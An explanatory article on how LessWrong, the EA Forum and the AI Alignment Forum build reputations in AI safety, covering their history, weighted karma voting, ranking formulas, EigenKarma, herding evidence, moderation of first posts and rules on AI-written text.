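# Forum karma, public writing and online visibility as sources of reputation in AI safety

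## What are these forums, and who reads them?

AI safety is the research, policy and organisational work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field publish at conferences and in journals, and many also write on three public websites: LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read these sites. Readers with accounts can comment and vote, and the votes add up to karma, a score for each post, comment and user. Regular writers become known this way, sometimes to people who hire researchers or award grants, so a newcomer without a relevant degree or a well-placed supervisor can have a reputation in the field before getting a job in it.

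Two overlapping communities built the sites. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and focuses on reasoning well and, from early on, on risks from AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and many of AI safety's funders and staff come from it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. In surveys of effective altruists, the share who had first heard of the movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2020.

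### Founders and owners

LessWrong is the oldest of the three. In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began a group blog called Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for LessWrong, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wanted a culture that could sustain itself while he returned to AI safety research and continued to find and train new researchers.

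*A Brief History of LessWrong* (Bloom 2019) describes the site's steady decline in 2015 and 2016, after which some users declared it dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over and relaunched it, giving LessWrong its first full-time developers. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum's article on LessWrong. Lightcone is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that also runs a conference campus and is funded mainly by private individuals. At the end of 2025 Habryka told donors that he expected to shut Lightcone down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year.

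The EA Forum opened in 2014 with posts from an older group blog, according to its own article, *Effective Altruism Forum*. Volunteers ran it until the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, announced in *Changes to the EA Forum* (2017) that it was taking over. CEA still runs the site, with a much smaller staff than it once had. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the departing head of CEA's online team put the current effort at a little over one and a half full-time jobs and named Toby Tremlett as now in charge of the forum and its moderators. Posts deal with charity evaluation, animal welfare, AI and, often, the movement's own quarrels. The departing head also wrote, with regret, that drama drew the most engagement and the worst comment sections.

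The Alignment Forum is the youngest and narrowest of the forums. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values and intentions that people want them to have. The LessWrong team opened a test version in July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Lightcone maintains the site, and a board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions. Only members may post directly. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The developers asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from one to five. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive 2.2.

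### Shared software, shared posts

LessWrong originally ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code, which its developers found hard to maintain. One community member later recalled a spammer who created hundreds of accounts, upvoted himself and downvoted people he disliked; the old moderation tools could not stop him. The LessWrong team wrote replacement software, Forum Magnum, in 2017. A year later CEA rebuilt the EA Forum on the same code with the team's help, as LessWrong's developers reported in *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched* (2018).

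Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, explained that the EA Forum and LessWrong had used exactly the same code until recently, but LessWrong had converted its version in 2025 and CEA had begun writing a new one from scratch. The first new pages went live in June 2026, and CEA expects the rest to take 12 to 18 months. The Alignment Forum and LessWrong still share both code and database.

A post on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment on it. Alignment Forum members can also promote a LessWrong post to their own site. The same account works on both, but the karma totals are separate. An unknown writer with no affiliation can therefore reach the field's established researchers. The EA Forum is less closely linked. Its authors can choose to copy a post to LessWrong, but after the 2026 change one user reported under Etherington's announcement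 that this had stopped working.

### Why a forum and not a journal

The Alignment Forum's founders decided against starting a journal or conference, which older sciences use to sort new work. In their launch statement, part of which the EA Forum's article on the site reproduces, they said their goal was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI and concluded that the most useful next step was an online hub for research. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but that the internet had since made possible a quicker and more comprehensive kind of peer review.

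The field's small size explains much of this. The founders counted between 50 and 100 people working in it in 2018, spread over several organisations with quite different approaches. They published on company blogs and personal sites, none of which suited a discussion among all of them. A journal would have had to find its authors, referees and readers among the same hundred people, and each exchange would have taken months.

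The field was also hard to enter, because much of what researchers knew was unpublished and newcomers had to learn it by talking to a few central figures. Lightcone has since estimated that in 2017 a person working from public material needed more than 200 hours to understand the field, if it was possible at all. It estimated that by 2020 the best posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. Lightcone built the sites and made these estimates in an appeal for donations. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave a more modest assessment in 2020, saying the forum had raised the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

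These sites were meant partly to help newcomers build a reputation. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, called easier entry for new people one of the core goals of the design. The launch statement said that a field must give potential researchers a chance to prove themselves, and that they could do so by commenting and posting on LessWrong until someone noticed.

Votes and comments may not be able to replace referees. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An Alignment Journal*, announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal because, in their view, forums gain speed by giving up quality certification and standing with institutions. A follow-up post on the journal's policies, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, says that forum feedback is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. The journal plans to pay referees roughly $500 to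 $2,000 per paper and to publish a guide by one of them beside each accepted article.

Both sides have a stake in the question, since Lightcone raises money on the strength of its forums and a new journal needs a gap to fill. Neither has measured how often forum comments catch errors that a referee would catch. But the editors' complaint seems plausible, because nobody on a forum has the job of reading a given post, and a difficult one by an unknown author may go unread. The founders' reason for avoiding journals has also weakened as the field has grown well past a hundred people.

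### Readers with power over careers

LessWrong had its busiest year so far in 2025, with about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views by Lightcone's count. The regulars are a narrower group. Of the 558 people who answered the site's 2023 survey, three quarters were men (not counting transgender respondents), almost half lived in the United States, and most were between 25 and 35.

A few hundred readers matter more to a career than the millions. At its launch the Alignment Forum drew its members from research organisations such as MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (which closed in 2024), from the AI companies DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and OpenAI, and from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Fellowships are another audience. The best known, MATS, pairs new researchers with established mentors,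 who often work at the companies and institutes where the fellows hope to get jobs. Victoria Krakovna, who advises the planned journal, is both a MATS mentor and a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team.

The forums' users also include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. When MacKinlay and Riedel introduce him as an adviser, they link to his Alignment Forum and LessWrong profiles right after his Google Scholar page, which lists his publications and citations. They evidently expect readers to take all three as credentials.

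Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who once evaluated Lightcone for funding, called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas. His team surveyed people it considered promising for reducing catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023. He considered their answers good evidence that the two sites had shaped many careers in AI safety. He also noted that people put off by the forums were unlikely to be in the sample. The surveys therefore can't measure how many able people left because of the forums.

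Lightcone itself says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. This claim deserves more caution because Lightcone made it while asking for money. A chief executive's reading habits are also weak evidence of how the company picks its staff.

### What a post can signal

None of these readers can observe ability directly. They rely on signals, meaning observable things that people use to judge a quality they cannot see. A signal is informative when able people can produce it more cheaply or easily than others can. The economist Michael Spence worked this out in 1973 with education as his example. Let $c_a$ be the cost of the signal to an able person, $c_b$ the cost to a less able one, and $V$ what either would gain from passing as able. The signal separates the two when

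$$c_a < V < c_b.$$

Suppose someone can write a technical post by rerunning a published experiment on a second language model, finding that the effect disappears, and putting the code online. This takes 40 hours for a person who knows the methods and 400 for a person who doesn't, and either would spend up to 100 hours to get a job interview. Only the first will write the post, so an employer learns something about the author just from seeing that it exists. If an AI system then cuts the second person's time to 60 hours, both will write it, and the employer will have to read closely or question the author to tell them apart.

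Lightcone says that submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025 and that many of them broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Automated checks can miss such text. One EA Forum user, commenting under the *EA Forum Update* post, reported that the Forum had labelled a post "more than 90% human-written" when a machine had written everything after the first sentence.

The effort behind a post makes it a useful signal only if readers can also tell good work from bad. People in the field use "legibility" to mean how easily an outsider can see and judge the quality of someone's work. A specialist can check a replication by running its code. A grantmaker with a different background may have to rely on the karma score and the names of the commenters, so the signal is only as good as the judgment of the people who voted and commented.

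### Four ways to sign a post

What a writer gains from a good post, or risks with a hostile one, depends on the name attached to it.

- Under a real name, praise and blame go straight to the person whom an employer would look up.
- A pseudonym is a lasting invented name that gathers its own reputation, separate from its owner's legal name; the essayist Gwern is a well-known case on LessWrong.
- A throwaway account, or burner, is one that a person makes for a single purpose and then abandons, so it starts with no reputation and keeps none.
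- Fully anonymous writing has no account of its own at all, and since LessWrong requires registration to post, such a writer needs someone else to publish the text.

The planned alignment journal would keep its referees anonymous while they judge a paper, partly to protect junior researchers from reprisals. *An Alignment Journal* proposes publishing their names by default once the journal accepts the paper.

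## How do votes become karma, and what does karma measure?

### What one vote is worth

LessWrong readers use buttons to raise or lower the karma of a post or comment. One click casts an ordinary vote. Holding the button down, or tapping twice on a phone, casts a strong one. LessWrong asks voters in its FAQ to upvote what they want to see more of, downvote what they want to see less of, and judge each item separately from its author.

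A vote from an established user counts for more than one from a newcomer. A page on the site by jimrandomh, one of LessWrong's developers, and others lists the values:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
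| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

From about 100 karma upwards, each further point on the strong vote takes roughly twice as much karma as the last. At each threshold $K$ in the table from 100 to 100,000 karma, the strong vote is within a point of

$$6+\log_2\!\left(\frac{K}{1000}\right).$$

One of the developers explained that they had tried a steeper scale, disliked the result and picked these numbers because they felt right. He later noticed that the steps from 11 to 13 points are oddly close together and could not remember why.

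Forum users sometimes disagree about how many points an ordinary vote can be worth, because the 2018 design gave users with 25,000 karma three-point votes. People who have read the site's code report that the developers removed the third point in February 2020. One of them found that the FAQ still linked to an old version of the file, which may be why some users still cite the higher figure. The published table also lists a maximum of two points.

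The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same values. The forum adopted weighted votes when it moved to LessWrong's software in late 2018. Before that, each vote counted for one point, and a commenter under *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalled that nobody re-weighted the old votes. Comments from those years can therefore show 13 points from 13 votes, which is rare now.

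If twenty newcomers with no karma each upvote a post, it gains 20 points. Two users with 25,000 karma each can give another post the same 20 points with one strong upvote each, or cancel the newcomers' votes by strongly downvoting the first post. In a list of posts, 20 points from two people look the same as 20 points from twenty, but readers can hover over the score to see how many people voted.

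The software adds the author's own strong vote to a new post, so a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10 points, while a newcomer's starts at 1. It also adds a vote from each co-author. One EA Forum user reported that a joint post had started at 8 or 9 points and ranked far above others published at the same time.

### Agreement has its own button

Readers tend to upvote what they agree with, even when instructed to vote on other grounds. LessWrong's developers tried several remedies on single posts, including one in the January *Open Thread* (2022), and on 24 June 2022 they gave all new comment threads a second pair of buttons. The first pair changes a comment's karma, while the second records whether the reader agrees with the comment and does not affect the author's total karma or how the site sorts comments. The EA Forum enabled the feature about two months later.

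A reader can now upvote a well-argued comment and still mark it as wrong. Several people said this was the appeal, and one wanted to search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement because they thought those were the most likely to contain a good argument they hadn't seen before. Others found the two judgments hard to separate. One said they couldn't distinguish "true" from "the sort of thing I want to see here" clearly enough to vote on each. A long-standing user found the disagreement tally so discouraging that they wanted to stop commenting, which ordinary downvotes had never made them want to do.

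Agreement votes carry the same weights as karma votes, so a single user can bring a comment's agreement score down to −10, as happened in the launch thread. Agreement voting was added only to comments. On posts, where most of a writer's reputation comes from, karma still combines approval of the conclusion with approval of the work.

### From a score to a front page, and back to votes

Karma decides how long people go on seeing a post. LessWrong's FAQ describes the ranking of its latest posts as the formula used by Hacker News, a technology news site. In outline, for a post with $p$ points that is $t$ hours old, that formula is

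$$\text{rank}=\frac{p}{(t+2)^{g}},$$

where $g$ sets how fast posts sink. With the value of 1.8 usually quoted for Hacker News, a two-hour-old post with 20 points ranks at about 1.6 and a ten-hour-old post with 100 points at about 1.1. The newer post appears higher. A few heavy votes in the first hours can therefore put a post in front of many more readers, some of whom will vote for it as well. Heavy downvotes do the reverse, and on the EA Forum a comment that falls to −5 collapses, so that a reader has to click to see it.

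A user's own karma is the sum of the scores of everything the user has written. Let $w(K)$ be the number of points that a user with karma $K$ adds or removes with a vote. The score $S_p$ of a post or comment $p$, and the karma $K_j$ of its author $j$, are then

$$S_p=\sum_i \pm\,w(K_i),\qquad K_j=\sum_{p\in P_j}S_p,$$

where $i$ runs over the people who voted on $p$ and $P_j$ is everything that $j$ has written. Karma appears on both sides. A newcomer whose first post earns 250 points can cast a four-point strong vote from then on, and will use it on other people's posts, which helps decide who gains influence next.

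This loop adds little to a majority's advantage, which comes mainly from having more people, as it would under equal votes. One EA Forum user imagined two camps, of 67 and 33 people, who upvote only their own side. If votes counted in direct proportion to karma, the larger camp's posts would start with twice the points of the smaller camp's, then get four times as many, then eight, then sixteen. Actual vote strength grows far more slowly with karma. If members of the larger camp have 5,000 karma and members of the smaller have 2,500, their strong votes are worth 8 and 7, so the larger camp's lead rises from about 2:1 to about 2.3:1 and then hardly changes.

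A more realistic worry is that most comments attract only a handful of votes, so one or two heavy ones determine how well received a comment appears. In another user's example, nine people give a comment two points each and three people with strong votes of 9, 8 and 7 vote it down. The comment ends at −6 and collapses, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it.

### The case for unequal votes

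A user commenting on LessWrong's *Vote strength* page recalled that the site weights votes partly to stop waves of new users from swamping it and its culture. One of the developers has compared unweighted voting to Reddit, where he said the top posts in a specialised section often have little to do with its subject, because they once reached the site's main page and outsiders voted on them. He argued that weighting makes scores easier to interpret, since roughly the same people determine them from one week to the next.

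It also makes fake accounts less useful, but ten new accounts still match one user with 25,000 karma. The man who once upvoted himself from hundreds of accounts on the old LessWrong would therefore still gain a lot of karma under the present table. Moderators now prevent this by enforcing a rule against voting from second accounts, either banning offenders or reversing their votes.

In April 2025 an EA Forum user posted *Poll* (2025), which asked readers to mark on a slider how far they agreed that voting power should rise with karma. Toby Tremlett, who works on the Forum at CEA, defended the system. He wrote that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that when he sees a post with negative karma, he usually agrees with the score. He accepted that karma is an imperfect measure of how useful a writer has been, but thought it correlated with good taste in what to promote. One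 participant answered that Reddit's forum for Excel users is about three times as busy and relies on volunteer moderators. Another replied that Excel users do not have to deal with anything like the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors.

Some people want the differences in vote weight to be larger. In the discussion under *Revisiting the karma system*, a critical EA Forum post from 2022, one user said he found the opinion of the best-informed users much more informative than the average. Critics replied that karma mostly shows who has been active for a long time. One of them wrote that this may be a fair guide to who knows what other forum users think, but a bad guide to who is well informed about reality. The problem is worse when karma earned on one subject counts on another. A user who earned 10,000 karma writing about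 animal welfare has a nine-point vote on a paper about neural networks, though the user who favored larger differences guessed that people with heavy votes mostly avoid topics they don't know.

The EA section of Reddit offers a rough comparison because everyone's vote there counts equally. One participant in the 2025 debate thought its discussions were not great, but conceded that this might have nothing to do with votes and that perhaps fewer committed people post there. Nobody in the debate had evidence to show which explanation was right.

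### The case against

*Revisiting the karma system* criticized the system because a small number of people could decide what everyone else sees. Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts, but their strong vote was already worth five points and close to reaching six. The most active users have the heaviest votes and are also the most likely to share the community's existing beliefs, so weighting votes would amplify any forum's tendency to favor those beliefs.

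Downvoting a person's posts also reduces that person's voting power. One participant in the 2025 debate said that when he argued against claims of innate racial differences, his older posts began to lose points as well, and his voting power fell with them. The Forum's rules forbid going through someone's history to downvote it, and moderators can look up who does it, but he pointed out that a few downvotes on each new post would never trigger an investigation. This is a single account from an interested party, but the rules do create the incentive he described to downvote opponents, whether or not many people act on it.

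Defenders doubted that the system had produced much conformity. They saw controversial posts do well, and one noted that Habryka, whose account then had the second-highest karma on the EA Forum, was among the sharpest critics of CEA. That defender proposed testing for conformity by comparing the most upvoted posts with the views of the highest-karma users, but suspected that those users had no common view.

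Users also disagreed about how much early downvotes matter. A user with a heavy vote can push a new post off the front page before others have seen it, which one commenter called anonymous censorship. Someone with access to LessWrong's traffic data replied that this rarely matters there, because many of the most active voters read a page listing every post, where a negative score even attracts a little extra attention. Two EA Forum users answered that they seldom looked beyond the front page. Both accounts can be true, because regulars and casual readers use a site differently, and a job-seeker's potential employer may well be a casual reader.

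Karma also rewards volume. *Please don't vote brigade* points out that someone with a few excellent, well-researched posts may have far less karma than someone with dozens of passable comments, especially if those comments are under popular posts, where votes are plentiful. A hundred comments at 5 points each bring 500 karma, while two careful reports at 100 points each bring 200. One of the EA Forum's highest-ranked users admitted in 2022 that he owed his position mainly to writing many comments that got one or two ordinary upvotes. Only four people had written more comments.

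He proposed basing vote strength partly on the average size of the votes a user receives. Others objected that people would then become more cautious, or write for a few enthusiasts likely to vote strongly. A 2025 proposal was to count the number of different people who have upvoted a user, minus the number who have downvoted, so that repeated upvotes from the same friends would not add to the total.

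Karma also depends on temperament, because nothing limits how often a user may cast strong votes and people differ a great deal in how readily they do. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* argues that strong votes amplify those who express themselves most forcefully. Its author compared the forum to a party where some guests interrupt and others wait, and said that as a woman she tended to state opinions less forcefully than male friends who were no more certain. Several people whose votes carry a lot of weight say they hold back. One LessWrong user said he used his 10-point vote much less than he would have used a 4-point vote, because it was so large compared with a comment's usual score. This restraint protects newcomers, but it also leaves more power to heavy voters who don't hold back.

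Twelve people in the 2025 debate have slider positions shown beside their comments. Nine leaned towards weighted voting and three against, though several supporters also wanted a smaller gap between vote weights or a ceiling on them. The sample excludes anyone the voting system had already driven away, as the man whose vote was shrinking pointed out.

The arguments for weighting votes mostly justify giving regulars more weight than strangers, and most of the gap in the table is already between those two groups. A user with 1,000 karma has six times a newcomer's strong vote, while a user with 100,000 has only about twice the strong vote of a user with 1,000. The extra weight at the top of the scale seems to add little protection against crowds or fake accounts. Justifying it requires the stronger claim that people with 100,000 karma judge better than people with 1,000, and no one in these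 debates had data on that. The forums could re-rank their old posts with equal votes to see how much weighting changes the order. A commenter suggested this in 2022 but warned that it would be difficult to say which ranking was right.

### Whose approval counts? EigenKarma and other designs

Another solution to the problem is to let each reader decide whose votes matter. The idea descends from PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it. This definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed something similar for politics, and Habryka experimented with it for LessWrong. *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 LessWrong post, reports that by 2019 he saw several drawbacks. New users would have either no influence or an arbitrary amount. Scores would shift whenever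 trust changed anywhere in the network, even if nobody had voted on the item, so writers would no longer see a clear reward for a post.

EigenKarma took the idea further and abolished the common score. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds tools for the AI safety community, had a prototype running by early 2023. Each upvote adds a little trust in the person who wrote the post, and some of that trust passes on to the people whom that person has upvoted. In a simplified version, suppose three quarters of a reader's upvotes have gone to Ana and a quarter to Ben. Half of Ana's upvotes have gone to Kim, and a tenth of Ben's. The reader's trust in Kim, whom the reader has never come across, is then

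$$0.75\times 0.5+0.25\times 0.1=0.4.$$

Another reader, who has only ever upvoted Ben, would see 0.1. A million upvotes from strangers would change neither figure.

The developers suggested that a grantmaker could start from a few trusted specialists, say in interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), and see which applicants those people rated highly. This would give an outsider a score from people competent to judge the work, which ordinary karma does not. But a commenter pointed out a privacy problem: anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. The developers agreed, saying they thought this could be made difficult but never impossible, and that the system would have to be voluntary. Another objection was that newcomers, whom nobody yet trusts, would remain invisible.

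In 2023, the AI safety research organisation Apart Research, the prize site Superlinear and a few other communities were testing EigenKarma, mostly through a Discord bot. Its lead developer was seeking $75,000 to work on it for a year. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum adopted it, and two years later EA Forum users were still debating the table they had inherited from LessWrong.

*Improving on the Karma System* proposed splitting karma in two. Readers would thank an author with one button and rate quality on a five-star scale. Ratings would carry more weight if they came from users whose past ratings had matched a moderator's careful assessment of randomly chosen posts. Writing popular posts would then not add weight to a user's ratings. However, the system would give moderators a great deal of power, and someone would have to pay for their assessments.

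### What the number tracks

Karma is a sum of votes, so it grows with the number of people who vote. When LessWrong introduced strong votes, one of its developers pointed out that if everyone votes according to how good a comment is, and the site adds up the votes, the total depends more on how many people saw the comment than on its quality. An average would behave differently, as would a measure that accounted for disagreement. With one-point votes, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

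The EA Forum's staff found that the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts had received less than a third of all karma that year. They attributed this to audience size. Readers specialise in global health, animal welfare or AI and hesitate to vote outside their field, but nearly all of them have a view on the community. For example, at one point per vote, a technical paper that only 60 readers can follow would score 60 if all of them upvoted it. A post about the Forum's choice of font would score 200 if 500 readers had an opinion on it and 350 upvoted the post while 150 downvoted it.

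Someone building a reputation in AI safety can earn several times as much karma from an essay about a quarrel as from a good research paper, and the total on their profile does not show which kind of writing earned it. The staff worried that authors would take karma as a sign of what the community valued and write more about the community itself. They were considering a separate section for such posts, and the ranking already placed them lower, but neither measure changes the karma an author receives.

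Scores from different years don't compare well either, because the audience has grown and each vote tends to add more points. One EA Forum post from 2014 had 70 points from 69 votes in 2019. By 2022 it had 179 points from 125 votes, so the 56 later votes added almost two points each. The Forum offers a ranking that corrects for this by dividing each post's karma by the average for its month. But users found in 2022 that most of its top posts were a year old or less, so the correction was probably too weak.

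Karma depends little on the effort behind a post. One researcher complained that a report that took five months and hundreds of hours had stayed on the front page for less than a day, and that he could get more engagement from a link he had posted in five minutes. *Improving on the Karma System* suggests that this happens because a person who skims can vote on dozens of posts in the time a careful reader needs for one, so quick impressions dominate the total. It adds that readers can easily reward what appeals to them at once and pass over what takes an hour to assess. This makes karma a weaker signal of ability, since an able newcomer would use work such as a long and difficult replication to stand out.

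It is much harder to establish whether karma follows quality within a single topic. One EA Forum user compared karma with a researcher's estimates of impact for ten posts that had won the Forum's prize. Ten posts is a small sample, and judges had already picked all of them as outstanding, so the comparison could not show whether karma separates good work from poor. Tremlett's impression that posts with negative karma usually deserve it applies to the bottom of the range, but employers would be more interested in the difference between 40 and 120 karma.

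A writer's fame may also affect karma. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* claims that well-known writers are over-represented on LessWrong's front page and at the top of its comment sections, and that weighted voting makes this worse. *Please don't vote brigade* adds that people who were already influential in effective altruism when they opened an account collect karma far more easily than unknown newcomers. Both claims are plausible, and the automatic self-vote gives them some support. But well-known writers may also be well known because they write good posts. To separate the effect of fame from that of quality, someone would have to show readers the same text with and without the famous name.

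### Do early votes pull in later ones?

*Improving on the Karma System* suggests that highly upvoted posts may attract further upvotes simply because they already have so many, though its author was less sure given how many contrarians use LessWrong. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the idea in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a social news site where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. About 4,000 received one fake upvote as soon as they appeared, about 2,000 received one fake downvote, and the rest received no fake vote.

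The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one, and comments with fake upvotes finished with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because later readers tended to correct them. The herding appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no significant effect under stories about economics or information technology.

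Comments got the extra point at random, so differences in quality cannot explain the result. This is much better evidence than anything the forums have produced about themselves, but it is less certain how far it applies to them. Every vote on the news site counted the same, whereas a veteran's post on LessWrong starts with several points, and the ranking formula then shows it to more people. Both differences could make herding stronger. If the 25% increase did carry over unchanged, a post that would have finished on 40 points would finish on 50, the same gain as one strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma.

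Voting habits on the forum may also counteract herding. Some LessWrong users vote to bring a comment to roughly the karma they think it deserves, so they upvote it at 4 but leave it alone at 12. If most users voted this way, they would correct for a lucky start. When the developers introduced strong votes, several people worried that a high opening score would therefore discourage further upvotes, the opposite of what happened on the news site. Technical AI posts may also be closer to the subjects where the researchers found no herding than to politics, though arguments about the community are surely closer to politics.

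As a remedy, one of LessWrong's developers suggested in 2018 that the site hide a comment's score until the reader has voted on it. Readers who want to judge for themselves can already hide scores, but *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* argues that this is nearly useless because everyone knows that other readers can still see them.

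## Who decides what is featured and who may post?

### The front page and curation

LessWrong's moderators decide whether each new post goes on the front page or stays on the author's personal blog, a part of the site that casual visitors rarely see. For the front page, they choose posts that should interest many readers, will still matter in a few years, and aim to explain more than to persuade. News, politics and quarrels within the community usually stay on personal blogs. Votes then rank the front-page posts.

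Moderators also curate a few posts a week. A curated post sits at the top of the front page, subscribers get it by email, and the moderator who picked it explains why in a public note. Moderators can curate a post without agreeing with all of it. One curated *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay about text written by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), but thought it stated one claim too strongly. The same moderator later drew on the essay in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), which announced new rules on AI text.

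In a comment on that announcement, a user cited a curated post on solar storms as a cautionary example of AI-assisted research and asked why it was still curated. Curation shows that someone on LessWrong's staff thought a post deserved a wide audience, but an employer can't infer from it that a specialist checked the work.

### A second vote, a year later

Most posts collect their karma within days. In LessWrong's annual review, which began in December 2019 with the posts of 2018, users judge posts again about a year or more after they came out. They nominate posts by voting for them, review the nominees in writing, and then vote a final time. At first only people with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Later reviews allowed votes from anyone whose account was older than the year under review, which still excludes accounts opened just to sway the result.

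Each voter has a budget of 500 points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more. A vote of weight $w$ costs

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{2}$$

points, so votes of weight 1, 4 and 9 cost 1, 10 and 45. The budget pays for eleven votes of weight 9 or fifty of weight 4. People who use strong votes freely, as ordinary karma lets them, soon run out of points.

About fifty winning posts enter a permanent collection, Best of LessWrong, and the site printed the winners from 2018 and 2019 as sets of small books. A place in the collection is probably a better signal than high karma, because voters have had time to see whether an idea held up and can read the reviews.

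But the review is better at demoting overrated posts than at promoting neglected ones. Someone has to remember a post to nominate it, and few people remember a post that dropped out of view on its first day. Comparing review results with original karma is also complicated, because the two rankings would partly agree even if karma were a poor guide to quality. Karma helped decide which posts people read, and voters can still see the old scores.

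### A newcomer's first post

A LessWrong team member reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears. Moderators used to have to choose between publishing weak submissions for users to vote down and blocking them without anyone else knowing. In 2023 they began rejecting more submissions and listing the rejected ones on a public page, usually with a reason, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023).

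The moderators' standard reasons for rejection include introductory AI content, muddled reasoning, not addressing earlier discussion of the topic, and an opening that doesn't make the main point clear. They advise newcomers to start with something short. Writers who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators or raise it in the monthly open thread.

One rejected writer had proposed a way to measure whether AI is aligned. The writer said moderators called the first draft too simple and a longer one too complex. A moderator then said his policy was not to read the post in enough detail to decide, and that he didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The writer tried the open thread and reported getting banned. Someone who later looked at the post found it scattered and very hard to follow, so the rejection may well have been right. But nobody had told the writer whether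 the idea was any good, which was what they had wanted to know.

Moderators read very little of some submissions because they receive so many poor ones. *LW moderation* (2023) treats screening as a classification problem. At a given level of skill, a moderator who lets in fewer bad posts will also turn away more good ones, and the right balance depends on how many new people are arriving.

Suppose moderators accept 80% of good first posts and 10% of bad ones. If ten of each arrive in a week, they publish eight good posts and one bad. If bad submissions rise to 200, they publish eight good posts and twenty bad. They might respond with a stricter standard that lets through only 1% of bad posts but 40% of good ones. They would then publish four good posts and two bad. Moderators would now reject half of the good newcomers they would once have accepted, though the newcomers' writing is no worse.

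The number of bad submissions has risen greatly, mainly because of AI. One moderator described about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, which took staff 5 to 15 minutes in total to skim and reject, or 25 to 75 seconds each. A user counted 507 posts on the public pages that were accepted in February 2026. If the moderator's figure also held that month, staff rejected about two obviously AI-written posts for every three posts they accepted.

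The same user found only about twelve rejections for AI writing that moderators had made by hand in six months, and argued that the problem was small. But that count left out rejections made by software, which were the vast majority. LessWrong's moderation log lists individual cases, not an overall rejection rate. A copy from 2024 includes a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" developed with an AI, a passage in Russian, a question about which books to take to a desert island, and a question about what readers would want from a job board for AI safety. A newcomer can learn from such examples what moderators dislike, but not how likely moderators are to accept a competent first paper.

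### Text written by AI

LessWrong's first detailed rules on AI writing, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), allowed authors to use AI as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for the result. They were to spend at least one minute per 50 words and had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. According to the 2026 announcement, the policy amounted in practice to a ban, which moderators enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users".

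Under the 2026 rules, authors must put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. They can still use AI to find facts, develop arguments or suggest small edits. If the AI rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, the passage needs a label. The site's detection software now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, even if they are by established users rather than newcomers, and the moderators have lowered that threshold. First-time writers may not use AI text at all. People who don't write fluent English can write in their own language and have an AI translate it word for word.

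The moderators justify this on the grounds that when a person writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about that person's beliefs and can ask about them. An AI can add the same sentence during an edit even if nobody was surprised. One user dictated two thirds of a long series and had an AI clean up the transcripts. The user saw no loss of quality at first, but on rereading found the cleaned-up transcripts basically useless to other people and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

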